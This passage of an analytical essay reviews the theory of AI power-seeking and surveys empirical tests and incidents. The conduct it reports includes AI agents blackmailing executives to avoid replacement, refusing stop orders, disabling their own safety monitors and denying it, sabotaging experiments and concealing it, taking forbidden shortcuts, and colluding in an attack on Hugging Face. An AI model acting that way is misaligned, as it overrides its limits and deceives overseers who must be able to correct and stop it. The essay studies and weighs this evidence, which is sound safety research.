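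Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards choices that lead to further choices, but he doubts that removing people would give it more of them. People might switch the agent off, but other thinking beings also force an agent to make decisions, so a world without them might offer fewer choices. The agent is also biased towards leaving less to chance, and an attempt to eliminate humanity might leave a great deal to chance because it would depend on how people reacted. Finally, people may help the agent satisfy some of its desires while threatening others.

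His point seems stronger against extinction than against disempowerment. A ruler who keeps his subjects alive can still trade with them, talk to them or put them to work, while stopping them from removing him. Gallow also counts decisions, and other agents force some decisions on us that we would rather avoid. A shopkeeper who has to choose between paying a gang and losing her windows has an extra decision but less power.

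### Near-absolute power

Most attempts to gain power involve trade-offs, such as the privacy that a new president gives up. Tarsney argues that these trade-offs would nearly disappear for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent could choose its favourite outcome, so no other position could be better by its own standards. For example, a dictator with absolute power who wanted a quiet life could arrange to have one.

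Real agents will probably never have absolute power, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can do makes only a small change in its expected utility. Tarsney concludes that nearly absolute power would tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless their prospects without it were very good or they would lose a lot by seeking it.

Tarsney leaves open how many agents would give in to this temptation if they might fail, because the answer depends on their goals and on what they would give up by trying. In a simple example, there are three possible outcomes, and each agent's utilities for them are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. We then rescale these so that the agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst 0, and its middle one m, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that seeks power gets its best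 outcome if it succeeds and its worst if it fails.

An agent that has no influence without power might face an equal chance of each outcome, so B is (1 + m) / 3. Another agent might be able to veto its worst outcome without seeking power and face an equal chance of the other two, so B is (1 + m) / 2. The table shows the share of agents that would seek power.

| Chance of success | No influence without power | Can veto the worst outcome |
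|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 80% |
| 99% | 100% | 98% |

Although a veto is a modest concession, it makes a large difference when success is uncertain and very little when success is nearly certain. This supports Tarsney's conclusion, as well as Carlsmith's view that much of the classic argument depends on how easy takeover would be.

Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many rivals, much like our own. Even the most powerful people today cannot hope for anything close to absolute power, and those who pursue power usually take great risks and give up attractive alternatives, such as a carefree private life. He thinks that in such a world, the claim that power is useful for almost any goal may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do.

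Rivals make a bid for power less likely to succeed, but they can also make it dangerous to do nothing, as Hobbes argued about people who would have been content with moderate power. If the general believes that another officer is about to seize control and shoot him, B is low, and he may rationally attempt a coup he does not want to lead. A world of many AI systems would be safer in this respect if each could count on being protected without having to defeat the others.

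### Aversion to power

An agent may also dislike seeking power in itself, apart from the risks. If this dislike could be arbitrarily strong, we could not be certain that the agent would seek power, however useful that power was. Tarsney accepts this and concludes that such preferences would refute any claim that agents will always take a particular kind of opportunity. But he thinks it might still be true that they are more likely than not to take it. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to think that it dislikes seeking power than that it likes it, so the two possibilities should balance.

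A small calculation suggests that this is right about the direction of the effect but leaves out its size. Suppose a more powerful position is worth 0.1 more to an agent, and the agent's taste for seeking power adds a random amount, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The agent will seek power whenever the taste is above −0.1, which has a probability of 55 per cent. If the taste could only lie between −0.05 and 0.05, the agent would always seek power. Likes and dislikes that are equally common therefore do not reverse the prediction, but strong ones can make it little better than chance. If the position were worth 0.9 more, the probability would rise to 95 per cent even with the wider range of tastes.

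We do know something about AI systems, however. Developers choose what to reward, and they will try to discourage power-seeking. In his earlier draft, Thorstad objected that theorems about random goals show what might happen if designers used no judgement, not what will happen when they do. But Carlsmith and Ngo both noted that training might make systems want power if those that gained more of it tended to score better. Evidence about training could therefore raise or lower the probability of power-seeking, and the symmetry argument cannot settle which.

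Whether an agent declines power also depends on exactly what it dislikes. A woman who would never cheat her sister out of an inheritance may accept it if her sister refuses it. An AI system averse to seizing power might likewise accept power that people hand over, or help another system seize it. Designers could try to broaden the aversion, but a system that avoided everything that might increase its influence could hardly run a business.

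How strong an inhibition must be to stop an agent from seeking power depends on how good its alternative is. In the formula, let success be worth 1 and failure 0. If B is 0.2, the agent needs an inhibition of at least 0.8 to refrain when success is certain. If B is 0.95, an inhibition of 0.05 is enough. A mild inhibition may therefore suffice for a system that is already doing well by its own standards, but it would be a poor safeguard in one that expects people to replace it tomorrow.

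### What would each side have to show?

Someone who can show that an AI system will have an easy route to nearly absolute power needs to assume very little about its goals to predict catastrophe. Without such a route, the prediction requires evidence about all five of Carlsmith's factors in the systems people will build, including how good the peaceful alternative would be for those systems and what they would lose if they tried to gain power and failed. It also requires a reason to think that their scruples would be weak or easy to get around. Gallow thinks that nobody can settle such matters by reasoning alone, and that researchers should study what desires, if any, AI systems are likely to have.

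Thorstad argues that policymakers now give the danger so much attention that those who warn of it owe them a correspondingly strong argument. He does not try to prove that AI systems will be safe. Tarsney observes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. These positions are compatible, because a prediction may lack adequate support and still be too likely to ignore. Thorstad and Tarsney could therefore agree about the evidence and disagree about how much caution it calls for.

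To show that AI systems would refrain from seeking power, one would need evidence that training gives them suitable motives as well as moral knowledge, and that these motives hold up in situations no test has reproduced, especially when a system could be sure of success. The evidence would also have to cover nearly all capable systems, because a single exception might be enough. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a one in a thousand chance of being an exception, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. Copies of the same model are not independent because they share their training, so they are more likely to be all safe or all unsafe, and testing one copy reveals more about the others.

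## Do AI systems tested so far seek power?

Language models and agents built on them sometimes break rules to finish a task. There is much less evidence that they gather power for general use, and researchers have hardly begun to test whether any one system does so regardless of its goal.

### What would count

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to install a database. If the work requires administrator rights, asking for them is part of the job. If the agent also gives itself lasting access to the company's other machines, which the job does not require, it has gained power, because that access is useful for many purposes. But if agents did this only when installing databases, they might have picked up a bad habit from examples of that work. If they sought power in general, they would also do so when pursuing other goals.

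A result supports the claim that AI systems seek power if a system gains or keeps widely useful means, goes beyond what its task requires, and does so across tasks with unrelated goals. On the convergence thesis, agents pursue power because it is useful to them, but an agent can take the same steps because it misread its instructions or is playing a villain in what looks like a thriller. So a good test changes how useful the extra means are and keeps everything else the same.

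### What models say about power

The earliest tests examined models' statements and their choices in stories. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write questionnaires for other models, and reported that larger models expressed a stronger wish to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Pan and colleagues (2023) built MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games labelled for the power players gain and the harm they do, and found that agents trained to score points tended to seek power and act unethically. But a game may reward a player for seizing a throne, which makes seizing it part of the task. Questionnaires have a plainer weakness, which is that a truthful answer can be rated as power-seeking. *Cortex* (2026), for example, uses a judge program to rate answers from 1 to 4 for power-seeking, and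 the judge's instructions cover answers that merely acknowledge the value of having influence, a value most people would also acknowledge.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that test whether models evade shutdown, hack, copy themselves, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to share their developers' aims, or deceive. A judge model decides whether each answer contains reasoning that pursues an instrumental goal.

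Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. After the model learned from example answers, 25 per cent of its responses counted as instrumental. This rose to 38 per cent after it also trained on pairs of answers, learning to favour the one marked as better. In the last stage, a program rewarded the model for answers it could verify as correct, as in mathematics. The rate peaked at 46 per cent early in this stage but fell to 12 per cent by the end. A larger model of the same family also had a lower rate at the end of this stage, at 22 per cent compared with 36 per cent after learning from examples.

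So rewarding a model for correct answers did not steadily make it talk more like a power-seeker. The peak is less certain than the fall, because a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak. They would have agreed on about half if both had said yes at random 46 per cent of the time. At the end of training they agreed on 88 per cent. Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether menacing prompts explained the pattern, and found that prompt framing accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. But the model only wrote about avoiding shutdown, and rewards for solving equations gave it little practice at gathering resources.

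Such scores also depend on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures this by adding a short suffix to each prompt that either encourages the model to protect its ability to finish the task or discourages it from doing so, then taking the difference between the two rates. If a sentence can shift a model's behavior a long way in either direction, the rate from a single prompt is weak evidence of a settled tendency.

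### Shortcuts in realistic work

Tests of agents with real tools avoid some of these problems. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like jobs on a computer, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each job had an official route and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team without approval or tampering with the controls that would shut down a machine. The prompt never suggested the shortcut. Software then checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account.

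Every model did every job three times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The table gives the number for each condition, calculated from the published totals and differences.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
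| The same, with critical stakes and existential wording | 3 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The agents broke the rule most often when they could not finish the job any other way. Because the task required the shortcut in that condition, taking it does not meet the standard for power-seeking, though an employer would still object to it. The condition that comes closest to meeting the standard is the one where the shortcut was clearly banned and the official route was open. The agents took the shortcut in 17 of those 840 runs, or 2 per cent.

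When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped and once if it did not. This fits the instrumental explanation better than the idea that the models were acting out a story about rogue machines, because that story would be just as dramatic if the shortcut did not help. Raising the stakes had no effect.

But the agents do not seem to have been gathering means for general use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases with the help of a model and found that 83 were shortcuts towards the assigned task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first. An agent seeking power in the goal-robust sense would have gathered means before it needed them.

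Training on task success may be enough to explain this behaviour. Developers reward models for finishing jobs, and a model that has learned to finish may treat a rule as one more obstacle. In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, which had accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had never taken a shortcut in the earlier tests, so training on task success need not produce this behaviour.

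Agents might also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. Reviewers found clear signs that the agent had recognised a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, ten of them without a shortcut, but an agent may notice this without mentioning it in writing.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, came closer to the standard because they defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them maintenance tasks in series of ten, with 2,800 tasks in all. A judge model flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of these, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent.

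To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers instructed one model to acquire privileges and to persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs, so it can catch blatant cases, but the test does not establish whether it catches subtle ones. The human reviewers also examined only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed, so the true rate of power-seeking could be higher.

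Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but much of its behavior may not have been power-seeking. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started on them unprompted, guessing from the names what they involved. Azarm and colleagues classed some of this as hallucination, in which a language model makes things up. A model can gain access it does not need because it is eager and confused, not only because it is scheming.

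Threatening agents with termination did not make them overstep more often. Azarm and colleagues told some agents that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tasks. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks when agents faced only this threat, and 14 of 700 when they faced no extra pressure. Task difficulty seemed to matter more. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of cases in which agents needed 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0 per cent of those in which they needed five or fewer. In both studies, agents overstepped mainly when they were stuck.

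Both studies used short tasks. An agent whose task lasts 25 steps has little reason to spend effort gaining power that would help later, and Azarm and colleagues recommend tasks that last days or weeks. Even at a rate of 1.4 per cent, an agent that completed 1,000 such tasks a day would overstep about 14 times a day.

### Threats of replacement and orders to stop

The best-known test, *Agentic Misalignment*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, found far higher rates. In it, 16 models from several developers worked as agents inside fictional companies, where they could read and send email. They learned either that the company planned to replace them or that its plans conflicted with the goal it had given them. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one version, according to a review of the research in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *IAs ameaçaram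 humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026).

Blackmail is a way of gaining power over someone, and an agent that avoids replacement keeps its ability to act. Models from every developer did such things at least some of the time, with different business goals, so the study comes closer to showing convergence than the office tasks do. But the researchers had deliberately left the agents few alternatives. The models may also have recognised a plot familiar from fiction, in which an executive's secret turns up just before the machine is due to be replaced, and continued the story. Anthropic offered some evidence against this reading. When it asked Claude to judge whether the situation was a test, Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it wrote that the situation was real.

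The researchers also removed both the threat and the goal conflict, and Anthropic reports that the misconduct then almost disappeared. That is evidence against a constant desire for power but not against instrumental reasoning, because an agent whose goal nobody threatens has no need to blackmail anyone. These agents resembled Hobbes's moderates, who reach for more power only when they feel insecure. The full convergence thesis also predicts that an agent with an open-ended goal will prepare for threats before any appear, but a few emails in a fictional office gave these agents little opportunity to do so.

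In May 2026 Anthropic reported that, after changes to its training, several later models never blackmailed anyone in the original test. It cautioned that models might already know about the test and that the improvement did not guarantee safety elsewhere. A follow-up that summer supported the second caution. Exame reports that in one simulated research project Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. In one of them it altered files so that an experiment appeared to work. The researchers had chosen scenarios to find failures, and warned that 20 runs per model were too few to rank the models. The interference was serious misconduct, but sabotaging an experiment does not by itself increase what an agent can do.

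Resistance to shutdown is easier to test but also easier to misread. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models often sabotaged a shutdown to keep solving simple maths problems. A later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions, which did not make clear whether the model should finish the problems or allow the shutdown.

Azarm and colleagues met a similar difficulty. They interrupted some runs with a security alert that told the agent to abandon its work and included a code given in the agent's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. An agent determined to keep working would also refuse, but Claude wrote that the alerts were attempts to trick it because they came as user messages rather than system messages. The researchers had no way to send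 Claude system messages in the middle of a conversation. GPT-5.2 asked for signed credentials. Developers train models to distrust such messages because attackers use them to hijack agents. Azarm and colleagues therefore counted the refusals separately from power-seeking, although an agent that refused this way in a real emergency would still be ignoring its operator's order to stop.

### The attack on Hugging Face

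In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within days they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' reasons. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They used AI agents to search about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the attackers wrote down as they worked. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended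 to release and described as highly persistent.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the test demands. Agents with these tasks looked for another way to pass. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they hoped to learn at Hugging Face how it worked. METR judged that learning about the scorer was their main motive, ahead of stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and it was the primary motive for about 60.

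OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its technical report that August. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company as calling the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". The article also reports that Stuart Russell sees the attack as a significant loss of control. These views are compatible, because OpenAI is describing what the agents were trying to do and Russell is describing whether people could stop them.

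Saying that a system was "trying to solve the task" is consistent with the convergence thesis. Omohundro's chess robot has only the goal of playing chess, and it steals because stealing helps it do that. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. A reader of the blog suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do so, which is a fair description of instrumental goals.

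Some of what the agents did went beyond any single task. Among the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. According to METR, agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. They also built tools for one another and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems. The agents in the office tasks took one shortcut after getting stuck, whereas these agents gathered tools and access before they knew what they would use them for. The test did not require any of this. METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on the check the agents feared, so they could have passed by submitting answers they had already obtained illegitimately.

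Individual agents nevertheless behaved less like power-seekers than the group as a whole, and did little to preserve themselves. Many volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their run, because the results would help the others. Some had already given up hope of passing, so they had little to lose. One with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects might be close to zero anyway. An agent trying to keep its own options open should have let the others take such risks, but METR did not notice free-riding of that kind.

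There are several other explanations for the agents' conduct. Impossible tasks can lead agents to cheat. OpenAI had also trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in some cases, so they may have taken messages from their peers as instructions. Of the 100 agents, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work. A misunderstanding of the rules is a less plausible explanation, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that it was allowed. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

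METR did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

By the standard set out above, the attack is the best evidence so far that AI agents will gather widely useful means that their task does not require. It is weak evidence of convergence, because all the agents had the same goal of passing the same test with the same scorer. Nobody knows whether the same model would have collected credentials if OpenAI had asked it to translate poems or plan a delivery route.

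### Incidents since the attack

*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to demonstrate how to use web pages, had sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, which the police system treated as spam. The model had misjudged what it was allowed to do, but it gained nothing by it.

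Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October are closer to power-seeking, because the agents interfered with monitoring. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that one agent, which had orders not to send messages on the company's chat app, switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. An unmonitored agent has more freedom to act, so the convergence thesis would predict this behavior. But the first agent may have been following its orders too literally, and NDTV does not report that either agent used the added freedom. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

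On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI was unsure of the cause, but thought the behaviour might come from safety training meant to make models resist hostile instructions hidden in what they read.

A model might also seek power out of habit, without needing it for any plan. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that a model could get this habit from reinforcement learning or from the character it has learned to play. Such a model might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a break-in helped a larger plan, so it could do serious damage attempting a takeover that had no chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from models that seek power rationally, because a rational model would wait until it could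 succeed.

Carlsmith's framework would give little warning of such a model, since poor odds would not deter it. A test like the one with the useless shortcut might give more. An agent that seeks access only because it helps should stop when the access no longer helps, as the office agents did, while one that seeks it out of habit should continue. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since deactivated that model.
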